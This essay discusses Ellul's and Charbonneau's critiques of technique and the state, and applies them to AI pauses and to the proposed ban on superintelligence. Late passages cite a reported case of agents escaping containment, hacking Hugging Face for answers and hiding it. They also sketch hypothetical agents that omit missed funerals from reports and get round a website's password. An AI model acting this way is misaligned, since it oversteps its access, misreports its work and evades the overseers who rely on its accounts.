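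Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under Herbert Marcuse, argues that many standards which now look purely technical began as political victories. One of his examples is the American steamboat. Boilers exploded for decades and killed thousands of passengers, but the owners resisted regulation because stronger boilers cost more. Congress did not impose effective safety rules until 1852. After that, engineers understood a boiler to be something with thick walls and a safety valve, and no one calculated what they could save by leaving these out.

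Ellul's answer was that the number of means was making people lose sight of ends, and that anyone who tried to restore the ends would have to do so by technical means. He describes planners who want to establish human needs by calculation and therefore leave out whatever they cannot calculate. A ministry that decides to take the beauty of the meadow into account will probably hire an economist to ask hikers how much they would pay to keep it. The ministry then weighs the beauty as a sum of money, which is usually small.

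That is a shrewd description of how ministries work, and it explains why people who care about things that are hard to measure so often lose. But it does not help Ellul explain the steamboats. Passengers had the end of not being scalded to death before any engineer calculated anything, and the boilers changed because of it. Congress acted through engineers and inspectors, but it still directed them.

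In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner kept Ellul's observation that technical systems escape control but dropped the claim that all technique does so. Winner's most useful idea is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, a space agency that has reached the Moon still has its engineers, launch pads and suppliers, so its managers will look for another destination that needs them. Winner added that large organizations often gain influence over their markets and the officials who regulate them.

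Winner's version has the advantage that it identifies the people who drift. It also makes autonomy a matter of degree, which an investigator can check in one industry at a time. Winner proposed a method for this: disconnect a technique for a while and see what people found they depended on. But in 1993 he also complained that the social-shaping school studied the groups who had a say in a design and neglected those who never had one. The farmer who milked by hand is an example of the neglected group, since no manufacturer of refrigerated tanks would have asked for her opinion.

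### Techniques that people refused

If technique is autonomous, nobody should be able to turn down an efficient method, but Ellul himself supplied a counterexample. He writes that the Greeks of the fifth century BC could have worked out the technical consequences of their science but did not wish to. They scorned material needs, thought contemplation the proper goal of the intellect and distrusted technique as a kind of brute force. Even Archimedes, in Ellul's telling, meant to have his machine destroyed once it had confirmed his figures. Ellul admired this refusal and called it self-control, the supreme Greek virtue. He denied that it was the fear of a primitive man who does not understand what he sees, and remarked that people now use that explanation to dismiss anyone frightened by modern techniques. The remark fits Mounier, though Ellul does not name him there.

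The Greek case is less clear than Ellul makes it. He lists slavery among the reasons why the Greeks despised manual work, and slave owners had little need for labour-saving machines. He also concedes that the Greeks were probably unable as well as unwilling to develop their techniques further. But if the Greeks refused any technique at all, then technique has not always been autonomous, and Ellul accepted this. He thought that techniques in earlier societies were few, local and slow to change, so people could adopt or reject them, and that this freedom disappeared with the Industrial Revolution.

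Ellul's critics need modern examples of societies giving up a technology, but some examples are easy to reconcile with his argument. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, so airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than Concorde's passengers did in 1980. But supersonic aircraft burned a lot of fuel to carry few people, so Ellul could argue that the more efficient method had won, as he predicted.

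Zwentendorf is much harder to explain away. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of fewer than 30,000, against starting up a finished nuclear power station on the Danube. The builders had already spent most of the money, and the plant would have been cheap to run, so it would have opened if efficiency settled such choices automatically.

Ellul could reply that the Austrians rejected a reactor but still needed the electricity it was meant to supply, and got it from other power stations and imports. Something similar happened after the European Community capped its farmers' milk sales in 1984. Farmers kept fewer cows and got more milk from each, so the cards, the measured feed and the breeding programmes continued to develop.

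These replies are factually sound, but they change Ellul's claim that nobody could check technique. They support the claim that when people check one technique, others keep growing around it. Reformers should plan for this, but Austria still has no working nuclear power station, which is evidence that people can check a particular technique.

### A six-week delay

AI development offers a current test of Ellul's argument, because some of the people who run it have been trying to slow it down. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks,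 from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

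The delay counts against Ellul's strong claim, because managers with strong commercial reasons to start training decided to wait for the sake of safety. It would count for less if they gave up nothing by waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised this possibility, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily find out.

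Ellul would also have noticed that the time was for security and alignment, which are themselves techniques. He describes the technicians' principle that a technical problem demands a technical solution. He calls the resulting solutions techniques "of the second degree", and counted the early "thinking machines" among them. He did not believe that they gave anyone control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, follows the principle when he expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. But Ellul dismisses these techniques too quickly, since brakes are also a technique of the second degree and they do let drivers stop their cars.

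Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed one activity while its researchers continued the rest of their work.

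This looks very much like self-augmentation, since progress comes from many lines of work at once and holding back one of them makes little difference to the total. However, the figure comes from a model, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. It also covers only one pause by one company, so it does not show that a broader or longer restriction would fail too.

The same model gives larger delays for stricter rules. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new AI model for research on the next one. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the coming acceleration, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first delay grows to about two months and the second to between three and a half and five months. Gould and Bostock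 (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They consider this disappointing, and explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. But if nobody could guide technique, all these delays ought to be close to zero.

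Companies in the model obey the rule by assumption. Ellul doubted whether people would ever adopt a rule that required a real sacrifice, and here the evidence is more favourable to him. Amodei believes that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, which is almost the opposite of Ellul's view. Yet Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Charbonneau and Ellul described much the same predicament in 1935.

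Ordinary rivalry could explain the AI companies' predicament without Ellul's theory. A company that stops alone falls behind the others, though it might gladly stop if they all did. Governments have sometimes solved such problems by treaty. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is also a political reason for building AI, whereas Ellul thought that politics follows technique. Ellul could answer that states compete over AI because they have come to measure power by technique, so the rivalry is one of the adaptations he described. As long as the race continues, the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

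The two explanations predict different results if the United States and China agree to limit AI research and can check on each other. If rivalry is the cause, progress should slow for as long as the agreement holds. If Ellul was right, officials would find reasons to loosen the limits, or researchers would get the same results by methods the agreement did not cover, as the dairy farmers did. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace.

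## Computers and the technical system: Ellul from 1977 to 1988

In 1954 Ellul had argued that techniques depend on one another, but he had seen nothing that coordinated their growth. By 1977, when he published *Le Système technicien*, he thought computers had begun to coordinate it. He now wrote of a technical system, meaning separate techniques that people have joined into a whole by passing information between them. For a few years he hoped that people could use computers to correct this system, or even to free workers from it. By 1988 he had given up both hopes.

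### How the parts join

Ellul uses the term "subsystems" for the large networks of modern life, such as the railways, the telephone, air transport, electricity supply and the army. Engineers and officials built each of them step by step, without a long-term plan. When two subsystems had to work together, somebody set up an institution, such as a committee of two ministries. Ellul thought these institutions were too rigid. Computers let the people who run one subsystem adjust it to the others through a constant exchange of data.

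Suppose fog delays a flight from Toulouse to Paris by fifty minutes, and computers handle the consequences without anyone making a telephone call. The air traffic computer sends the new landing time to the airline's computer, which calculates that forty passengers will miss the last flight to Montreal by ten minutes and books them on the next day's flight. It sends the new bookings to a hotel's computer, which reserves forty rooms, and to a caterer's computer, which removes forty dinners from the Montreal order. Another program calculates that the Toulouse crew will exceed its legal hours and calls in a reserve crew.

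In 1955 clerks would have done a smaller version of this by telephone, and one of them might have persuaded the Montreal captain to wait ten minutes. Ellul says that people have no place in this work because nobody had ever done it before. He exaggerates, though no team of clerks could have done it for every flight in Europe at once. People still decide how the chain works, since somebody chose the minute at which a connection closes, but they decide in advance, without meeting the forty passengers.

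Ellul warned that a fault in one subsystem would block the whole. Something like this happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The links Ellul described exist, and they can make distant organizations fail together. But most trains and power stations kept running that day, so the subsystems are more loosely connected than he supposed.

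He also thought that no law could protect people once the state had joined its files on them, because a government that respected its citizens would not need the law and any other government would ignore it. This overlooks the many governments that would like to pry but usually obey the courts. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French plan, called SAFARI, to link administrative files through each citizen's identity number. The outcry stopped the plan, and in January 1978, a few months after Ellul's book appeared, Parliament passed a data protection law and created an authority to enforce it. The law did not stop the state from collecting far more data later. Vitalis (2015), in *La « révolution numérique »*, reads the digital revolution through Ellul and finds that it gave people new freedoms but subjected them to greater control, which seems about right.

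### The missing thermostat

Ellul's most original claim in 1977 was that the technical system has no feedback. He used "feedback" to mean checking the results of a process and, when they are bad, changing the process at its source. A thermostat does this by turning down the boiler when a room gets too hot. Opening a window also cools the room, but the boiler keeps running.

Ellul thought that modern societies mostly relieve the effects of technical problems without correcting the causes. When work becomes too complex for some people, the state pays for social services to look after them, and when life becomes dull, companies sell television and travel. His main example of an uncorrected cause was French housing. For twenty years, builders had put up blocks to the cheapest technical standard, although everyone could see that the social results were disastrous. He also mentioned Concorde and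 a rubbish incinerator at Pau.

Ellul's explanation is that the people who run a subsystem receive information mainly about its own performance. A housing office records what each flat cost and how many it finished in a year, but not whether the tenants are lonely. Someone outside the office has to notice the loneliness and get the office to build differently. He thought computers could record much of this kind of harm, but only people could connect those records to the decisions that had caused the harm.

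People have an essential role in Ellul's theory, though he gives little reason to expect them to fill it. They live inside the system and have learned to judge by its standards, so good intentions are not enough. If technique is autonomous, technicians will reject a correction that comes from outside. Ellul expected technicians to solve some problems in the ordinary course of their work, including pollution and unemployment, but he did not think they could restore natural rhythms or the quality of life.

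The housing example does not support Ellul as well as he thought. In March 1973 Olivier Guichard, the minister responsible for housing, issued a circular against building any more of the great estates, partly because of what they did to the people who lived there. The circular came very late and did not repair the existing blocks, but it changed the process at its source. Because it came from a politician responding to complaints, it supports Ellul's view that feedback has to pass through people, but it counts against his view that the builders could not turn back.

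Ellul never says how much correction would prove him wrong. If a reform succeeds, he can call it a compensation that helps the system grow. This makes his general claim very hard to test, but an investigator can still ask what harm the staff of any particular office hear about and whether they have the power to act on it.

### The hope of 1982

In 1977 Ellul expected computers to strengthen centralization and the power of technicians, because they had arrived in a centralized state where technicians already held power. He dismissed the idea that computers would spread power more widely, but granted that a computer could help individuals in a society without these features. *Changer de révolution* (1982), whose subtitle means "the inescapable proletariat", builds on that exception.

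According to *Mudar de revolução*, a notice of the book by its Brazilian publisher, Editora Rocco, Ellul argued that industrial society itself creates a proletariat, so communist countries had one too. But he now thought that the technology that had enslaved workers could serve a far more radical revolution. Small, cheap computers made decentralized work and more free time possible, but achieving them would also require a socialism of liberty, in the tradition of the anarchists Proudhon and Bakunin, and a complete change in how society pays people and distributes goods.

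A hypothetical example of five joiners in a village shows why he insisted on the second condition. With a small computer, they can handle orders and accounts that once needed a head office. If they own the workshop and sell to many customers, they have gained real independence. But if one chain of shops buys everything they make, the chain can use the same computer to set their prices and check their output every evening.

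Ellul withdrew this hope in the foreword to *Le Bluff technologique* (1988; in English, *The Technological Bluff*). He says there had been perhaps a few months, or at most a few years, in which to act, and that this time had passed: "It is now too late to change the course of technique" (p. xiii). He blames the French socialists for busying themselves with nationalization and other nineteenth-century problems, and computer scientists for working on theatre bookings and rocket guidance (p. 101). This explains why nobody acted in the early 1980s, but not why acting later would have failed.

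Ellul denied that he had changed his mind about technique, and he had a point, since the condition he set in 1982 was already implicit in 1977. But his estimate of the chances had changed. He was also more open about his mistakes than his reputation suggests. He admitted that in 1977 he had expected computers to level off once they were fast enough (p. 1). Mounier had made the same error about the telephone. In its review of the English translation, Kirkus Reviews reported that Ellul planned a further volume on feedback. He had begun a book on computers in 1978 but abandoned it after two hundred pages because he was always two years behind (p. xiv).

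Ellul also revised the feedback claim. In *The Technological Bluff* he finds two kinds of feedback, both beyond anyone's control (pp. 100–106). The first speeds technique up, because politicians fund research in the hope of growth, and scientists need ever better instruments, which lead to further discoveries. The second slows it down, because money runs out. A hospital cannot buy every new scanner and also pay for enough beds. Ellul concludes that "the game is lost", since neither kind responds to human purposes. But a hospital board that chooses beds over a scanner is responding to a human purpose, even if a shortage of money forced it to choose.

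### Four propositions

In the same book Ellul develops his old view that technique is not neutral. He now calls technical progress ambivalent and explains this in four propositions (p. 39).

1. **All technical progress has its price.** Machines spared workers' muscles, but the faster pace and constant attention wore out their nerves. Ellul cites a 1980 trade union study that found insomnia to be the basic problem of modern workers (p. 43).
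2. **It raises more and greater problems than it solves.** Vaccines and hygiene kept children alive, and the population then grew faster than he thought farmers could feed it (pp. 51–52).
3. **Its harmful effects are inseparable from its beneficial ones.** American factories cleaned solid particles out of their smoke. The particles had been preventing acids from forming, so the cleaner smoke produced acid rain (p. 59).
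4. **It has many unforeseen effects.** Farmers cleared forests to grow cotton and maize, and after thirty or forty years the soil in some places had turned to dust (p. 63).

The first and fourth propositions hold up well, because they claim little more than that technical advances have drawbacks and that some of these will be unexpected. The second conflicts with Ellul's own claim that the gains and losses from an advance are of different kinds and that nobody can compare them (p. 46). Without a comparison, he cannot know that the new problems are greater. Later evidence also weakens his example. In the 35 years after 1988, the world's population grew by more than half, while the share of people going hungry fell.

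The third proposition is too strong. Engineers also learned to remove sulphur from smoke, and acid rain in North America and Europe declined sharply. Ellul asked whether anyone could conceive of stopping the manufacture of aerosols, whose gases were destroying the ozone layer (p. 69). In September 1987, before his book was published, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and began to phase out those gases. People kept using spray cans with different gases, which separated a good effect from a bad one.

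Ellul drew a rule from the propositions. If a venture carries a considerable potential risk, he says, it is wise not to undertake it, even if the risk is distant or normally unforeseeable (p. 71). He adds that nobody will apply this rule. Elsewhere he argues, following Patrick Lagadec's work on major industrial accidents, that a good safety record proves little when one disaster could overturn the statistics (p. 98). He was thinking of nuclear power and chemical plants, but anyone who accepts the rule has a reason to take AI takeover scenarios seriously, whatever Ellul thought of thinking machines.

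### What the bluff is

Ellul used the French word *technique* for technical methods and *technologie* for talk about them, so by "technological bluff" he meant misleading talk about technique, not machines that fail to work. He argued that politicians, journalists and advertisers present technique as the only answer to every problem, from unemployment to the meaning of life, while exaggerating its possibilities a hundredfold and hiding its drawbacks (p. xvi).

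Ellul criticized the French policy of teaching all children to use computers. In 1985 the government announced plans to put about 120,000 machines into schools. Ellul objected that few of the children would find work in computing (p. 4). He was right to doubt the promise of jobs, but he judged the policy too narrowly, since most office workers now need a computer.

Ellul thought the bluff had changed how people accept new techniques. Planners had once tried to adapt people to machines by force, and people had resisted. By the 1980s nobody needed to force them, because the new devices were familiar and pleasant and there seemed to be nothing to oppose. He called this an encirclement and said nobody had planned it (p. 18). Bernanos had feared something very similar when he wrote of people who want only what machines can give.

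The idea gives readers a practical test, which is how much room a speaker gives to harms. Ellul applies it to the futurist Albert Ducrocq, whose book has hundreds of pages on marvels and nothing on pollution (p. 99). Ellul's own book does rather badly on the same test, since he concedes that technique brings considerable benefits but spends most of his pages on its harms.

### Chess, theorems and machine thought

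Ellul discusses machine thought mainly in chapter 4 of *Le Système technicien*, where he is scornful of the idea. He had read the American writer David Rorvik, who predicted that computers would feel friendship and succeed human beings as the next stage of evolution. Ellul calls the stories about computers having feelings stupid. He also notes that somebody would still have to supply the instructions for the self-copying machine described by the mathematician John von Neumann.

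Ellul wrote that chess-playing machines were still a fantasy, that translation programs produced nonsense, and that computers had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". In his view, computers could not respond well to events their programmers had not foreseen. They also dealt only in yes and no, and he feared that people who worked with them would lose the ability to hold two opposed ideas together.

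Some of this was already wrong when he published it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, a problem more than a century old. In February 1977 a program won the Minnesota Open chess tournament. Another began translating Canadian weather forecasts into French that same year. Computers later passed the other limits he had described. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s, and AI systems now regularly prove new theorems.

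Ellul went wrong because he assumed that a computer can only follow rules that somebody has written for it. A language model learns from text, and it can answer questions that none of its makers thought of. His argument about yes and no also fails, because a computer that stores everything as ones and zeros can still use them to represent a probability of 0.7, just as a printer can use black dots to make grey.

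*The Technological Bluff* has only brief remarks on the subject in its opening chapters. Ellul observes that the computer seems able to do everything from writing poetry to making political and military decisions (p. 5). He lists the relation between human and artificial intelligence among the great questions of the age (p. 10). He also says it is an illusion to hope for a machine that will make managers' decisions for them, even though the number of decisions is crushing them (p. 57).

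### An agent at the airline

Many companies now hand decisions of that kind to AI agents, which use other software to carry them out. Suppose the airline has an agent rebook its forty passengers. One passenger writes that she is travelling to her father's funeral. The computers in the earlier chain had no field for a funeral, but the agent can read her message and find her a seat through London that night. At the end of the month it can also report that eleven people missed a funeral or a wedding because of the rule on connections.

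The agent fits Ellul's account of the technical system very well, since it connects more subsystems than the old programs did and needs fewer people to do it. But Ellul also thought that computers could handle only what people had turned into technical data, and that a person would have to report everything else back to the source. The agent does not fit this account of feedback, because it has reported back a fact about grief.

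Somebody still has to decide that a missed funeral counts as an error. If the managers have told the agent to keep costs down, it may offer the passenger a voucher and leave missed funerals out of its report. If they also let it set the connection times, it would correct the process at its source, which Ellul said no machine could do, but by a standard that doesn't count her missed funeral as an error.

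Ellul wrote that the technical system has no intention or objective, so he looked for danger in the standards that people build into it and then forget. An AI agent does have an objective, at least in the sense that it works towards a goal. Ellul's theory does not account for the possibility that an agent will misread the goal its managers gave it.

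## Total organization: Charbonneau on the state, nature and catastrophe

Ellul complained that nobody could correct the technical system, but Charbonneau was more worried about what would happen when somebody tried. He expected states to take on the job as growth became more dangerous, and he thought they could do it only through total organization, the management of every part of life and nature. He developed the idea in *L'État* ("The State") during and after the Second World War. Over the next three decades he applied it to the countryside, economic growth and the environmental movement.

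### The great moult

Charbonneau called what was happening to the modern world *la grande mue*, the great moult. He thought humanity was replacing its whole way of life, as a moulting animal replaces its covering. He treated industry, modern war and the growth of the state as one change, caused by the runaway increase in human power since the rise of science and machinery. At the Nistos camp in the summer of 1939, he swore before a few friends to devote himself to this change, alone if he had to, and to take up no other cause, however urgent.

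Charbonneau kept his word, which required some sacrifice. *Charbonneau contre l’Etat totalitaire*, an interview by the French anti-industrial group Pièces et main d’œuvre, quotes his account of the war. The group was interviewing an admirer who helped to reissue *L'État* in 2020. A representative of *Esprit* invited Charbonneau to join a Resistance network, but he refused, though he already knew about Nazi antisemitism. Near the end of his life he wrote that the flash of Hiroshima had reminded him that he had been right to keep to the essential.

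Hiroshima supports part of that. A democracy had built the bomb, using a secret organization of scientists, factories and soldiers that employed more than 100,000 people, so defeating Hitler had not stopped the moult. But the bomb doesn't show that Charbonneau had to choose, since Ellul hid people from the Germans and still wrote his book on technique.

War was also Charbonneau's best evidence that the three developments were one. In a paper from 1938 or 1939, he argued that a modern army needs technicians more than heroes, and that the war machine takes in the whole of society. To win, a country must adopt state control, censorship and economic self-sufficiency, whatever its ideology. He then lived through this himself, and *L'État* describes how rationing changed people's relation to their work, because they could no longer count on it for food and had to wait for "them" to hand something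 out.

He concluded that the only revolution total war leaves behind is the concentration of power in the state. The French state did give up one of its most intrusive powers when it abolished rationing in 1949, the year he finished the book. But it kept its new planning commission and the coal mines and power stations it had recently nationalized.

### A machine that works on people

A spinning mill mechanizes one process, but the state, Charbonneau wrote, tends to mechanize social life as a whole, with man as its raw material. Organization becomes total when people can do nothing without it. An elected government could bring this about without any particular cruelty, through schools, railways, food supply and insurance, each of them useful. By then people could hardly fight the state, because their society could not exist without it.

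Charbonneau thought the archive and the index card were the most formidable weapons of the police, more so than machine guns and tear gas. He saw the police shifting from punishing crimes to preventing them. He imagined a day when conquest, or "even an international agreement", would merge the world's police forces into an enormous net that held the whole Earth and closed the last places of refuge.

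*L'État* contains a criticism of the anarchists that explains much of Charbonneau's later work. He says they were right that there is no freedom in the state, but they condemned the state while adoring the progress that made it grow. Anyone who wanted less of the state would have to accept less progress.

In *Le Jardin de Babylone* (1969) Charbonneau extended the argument to nature. The book grew out of a wartime manuscript, *Pan se meurt* ("Pan Is Dying"), in which he wrote that nature and freedom had become the same thing for his contemporaries, who went to the country for room to move and a more intense life with others. He feared that only machines would be left in the fields and that cities would eventually merge. In 1972 he and Maurice Bardet published an album of photographs showing how development was spoiling the French landscape. The bibliography *Bernard Charbonneau resources updated*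 (2023) lists a later reissue of part of the album as *Vers la banlieue totale* ("Towards the Total Suburb"). He did not think national parks were the answer, because he saw a park with wardens and marked paths as the public garden of a city that had taken over everything else.

### System or chaos

*Le Système et le chaos* (1973) is subtitled "A Critique of Exponential Development". Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same proportion each year. The French economy was then growing by roughly 5 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in about 14 years and grows about thirtyfold in a 70-year lifetime, while the country stays the same size.

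Charbonneau's own fishing illustrates what he thought would follow. While teaching in Pau during the war, he used to set a line from a footbridge in the evening and collect it on his way to work, and one morning he arrived at school with a pike in his bicycle bag. Suppose a paper mill opens upstream and a new suburb sends five hundred anglers to the river. If nobody intervenes, the fish die. If the prefect steps in, he needs permits, a closed season, wardens and a laboratory to test the water. The pike may come back, but a teacher can no longer fish from the bridge whenever he likes. And because officials now monitor the water, the mill can expand up to the legal limit, which requires more monitoring.

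The teacher loses his freedom whether he loses the river to chaos or can use it only as the system allows. Charbonneau also thought that people in a chaotic society would end up begging for a system, because frightened people want someone to take charge. In his view, the only way out was to limit growth before the valley needed so much management.

Charbonneau describes well how rules accumulate, but he is less convincing when he presents the dead river and the total system as the only choices. An angler who needs a permit has lost some freedom, but not much, and most societies spend a long time somewhere between these extremes. His word "total" covers both the fishing warden and the secret policeman. To distinguish them, we have to ask how many people the authorities must watch, and how closely.

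Charbonneau's solution also has a difficulty, because somebody has to stop the mill. His best defence is that refusing a mill takes one decision, whereas managing it takes a permanent staff. This defence works for mills because nobody can build one in secret.

### The people who will manage the shortage

By 1980 France had a green movement, and Charbonneau wrote for its press. *Le Feu vert*, his criticism of the movement from inside, contains the prediction his admirers quote most. He expected that those in power would one day practise ecology because they had no alternative, not because the small opposition had persuaded them. The people responsible for ruining the earth would organize the rescue of what little remained, and would manage scarcity as they had managed abundance. He wrote that they believed only in power, not in development or ecology.

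An ecological emergency could justify total organization better than any ideology had. Few people will defend their freedom to drive or build when water is running out, and the government may be right about the shortage. Charbonneau warned that such a regime could come from the left as easily as from the right.

Pièces et main d'œuvre treat the Covid lockdown of 2020 as confirmation of Charbonneau's view. That spring, people in France had to carry a signed form giving their reason for being outside, and very few refused. The government dropped the forms in May, brought them back in the autumn and ended them in 2021. Charbonneau was right about how quickly a free country can accept such rules in an emergency, but he gave too little weight to the possibility that it would drop them afterwards.

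### Where he parts from Ellul

When Ellul and Charbonneau divided their subjects, Ellul had expected to take the state himself because he was a lawyer. Their books differ more than he suggested when he later said that each could have said what the other did. In Ellul's account, nobody controls technique, while Charbonneau wrote that the machine is power and that the powerful use it. Charbonneau could therefore point to people who gain from the process, such as ministers, senior officials and the owners of large firms.

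He also relied more on what he had lived through. On the last page of *L'État*, he names his own life in France, from the First World War to the Second, as the book's most important source. This makes his pages on queues and the dying countryside vivid, but they don't prove much, since a man who had gone hungry on the dole in 1935 might remember the post-war state for feeding him.

Ellul could hope that God would intervene. Charbonneau, without that faith, told his readers not to wait for anyone else to free them. The timing of any limit on growth mattered much more to him because he expected no rescue if people left it too late.

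### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill has not become law, but it is a real attempt to prevent a catastrophe by limiting a technology, so it is a fair test of the dilemma.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second definition makes a takeover scenario part of a legal definition. Sanders and Casar would permanently ban both kinds of AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according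 to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that AI companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The secretary would also decide what counts as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

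*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. The magazine objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Charbonneau had observed the same shift from punishment to prevention in policing.

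Supporters of the bill can answer Charbonneau with his own argument. If governments impose their harshest controls when they have no alternative left, the worst time to start controlling AI is after a disaster, and a ban in 2026 is better than martial law later. Banning superintelligence is also like refusing the mill, since nobody would have to manage a technology that was never built. The authorities would not need to watch many people, because training the most advanced models takes very large data centres, which only a few companies can afford.

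Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev. The comparison helps his case because the treaty's inspectors reduced a terrible danger without managing anybody's life. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors waited outside a factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Charbonneau's side is most convincing about what happens after the pause. Once the department had its rules, every company below the line could resume growing under permits, like the mill with its monitored water. The department would become more important as AI became more dangerous, so its staff would have little reason to want the growth to stop.

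Complete access is also a worry because millions of people have discussed their illnesses, marriages and politics with AI systems. Unless Congress excluded those records, officials could reach an archive far more intimate than any card index of 1949. The ban on possession also extends beyond companies and would presumably cover a student who downloaded a model with one of the listed traits. Finally, the sponsors want international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, because a ban would fail if it left any refuge, and this would make the ban as inescapable as Charbonneau's net over the Earth.

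### Would lighter limits do?

Congress is also considering narrower proposals. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) describes one from July that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Officials could use this power only if they learned of a problem in time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts a case the sponsors cite, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. To catch such an incident early, officials would have to trust the company's own monitoring or place inspectors inside the company.

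Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. It would cover less than the full Act but might be just as intrusive, because inspectors would have to follow researchers' work closely to tell whether they were letting a model design its successor.

Sanders came closest to Charbonneau's remedy in March, when he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill would limit growth directly, and enforcing it would require almost no surveillance because anyone can see a building site from the road. But existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could still improve models in them.

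The limits in these proposals that are easiest to check also leave the most danger in place. Congress could make the stricter ones safer by keeping the department away from users' conversations, requiring warrants and setting an end date for its powers. Charbonneau would have doubted that such protections could survive an emergency, and France's experience in 2020 and 2021 gives some support to both views.

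If dangerous AI continues to need huge data centres, inspectors at a limited number of sites could do for AI roughly what they did at Votkinsk, and Charbonneau's dilemma would be false in this case. But if better methods let a small firm or a single student build equally dangerous AI, a government could prevent it only by watching a great many people very closely. Charbonneau would then be right about what control would require, and people who fear both the catastrophe and the control would have a strong reason to limit AI development before those methods exist.

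## Where the danger lies: people made into robots or machines that act

Charbonneau worried about the controls that frightened people might accept in order to prevent a catastrophe. Neither he nor the other French critics expected a catastrophe in which machines acted against people. Their reasons amount to an argument, although none of them set it out step by step:

1. Machines have no ends of their own.
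2. The worst thing that people can lose is their freedom and inner life.
3. People lose these by adapting to technique, mostly without anyone forcing them.
4. Stories about machines in revolt hide the responsibility of the people who build and use them.
5. So attention belongs to what is happening to people now.

Ellul comes closest to the opening claim when he writes that the technical system has no intention or objective. The judgment about inner life comes from Bernanos, and he and Ellul both describe the adaptation. The claim about revolt stories is more loosely based on their work. Ellul scorned predictions that computers would succeed human beings, and Bernanos thought irresponsibility was the great temptation of his age, but Bender and Hanna make the point about AI much more directly. Mounier would have rejected much of the argument.

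To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs to assume that AI could not take control away from people unless it had ends of its own. A dam has no ends and can still drown a valley, so this assumption needs support. Whether it holds depends on what counts as an "end".

### Goals without a will

For a personalist, an end is something that a free being chooses and can answer for. Nobody has shown that any machine has ends of that kind. But a system can pursue a goal in a weaker sense, without consciousness or a will, if it keeps arriving at the same result from different starting points and changes its steps when something gets in the way. An observer can check for this without knowing whether the system feels anything.

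Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow described such machines in a 1943 article, before Bernanos wrote his book. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks a ship and turns when the ship turns. The torpedo does not hate the ship. Its engineers chose the goal but left the course to the mechanism, because they did not know which way the captain would steer.

AI agents have much more freedom than a torpedo in how they reach a goal. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a great many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A user then sets a new task in ordinary words, and nobody writes out the steps. Suppose a shop asks an agent to collect the prices of forty rival products, and one of the websites requires a password. An agent that has learned above all to finish its tasks may look for another way in.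 It would do so without hostility to the website, treating the password much as it would treat a broken link, as an obstacle to completing the list.

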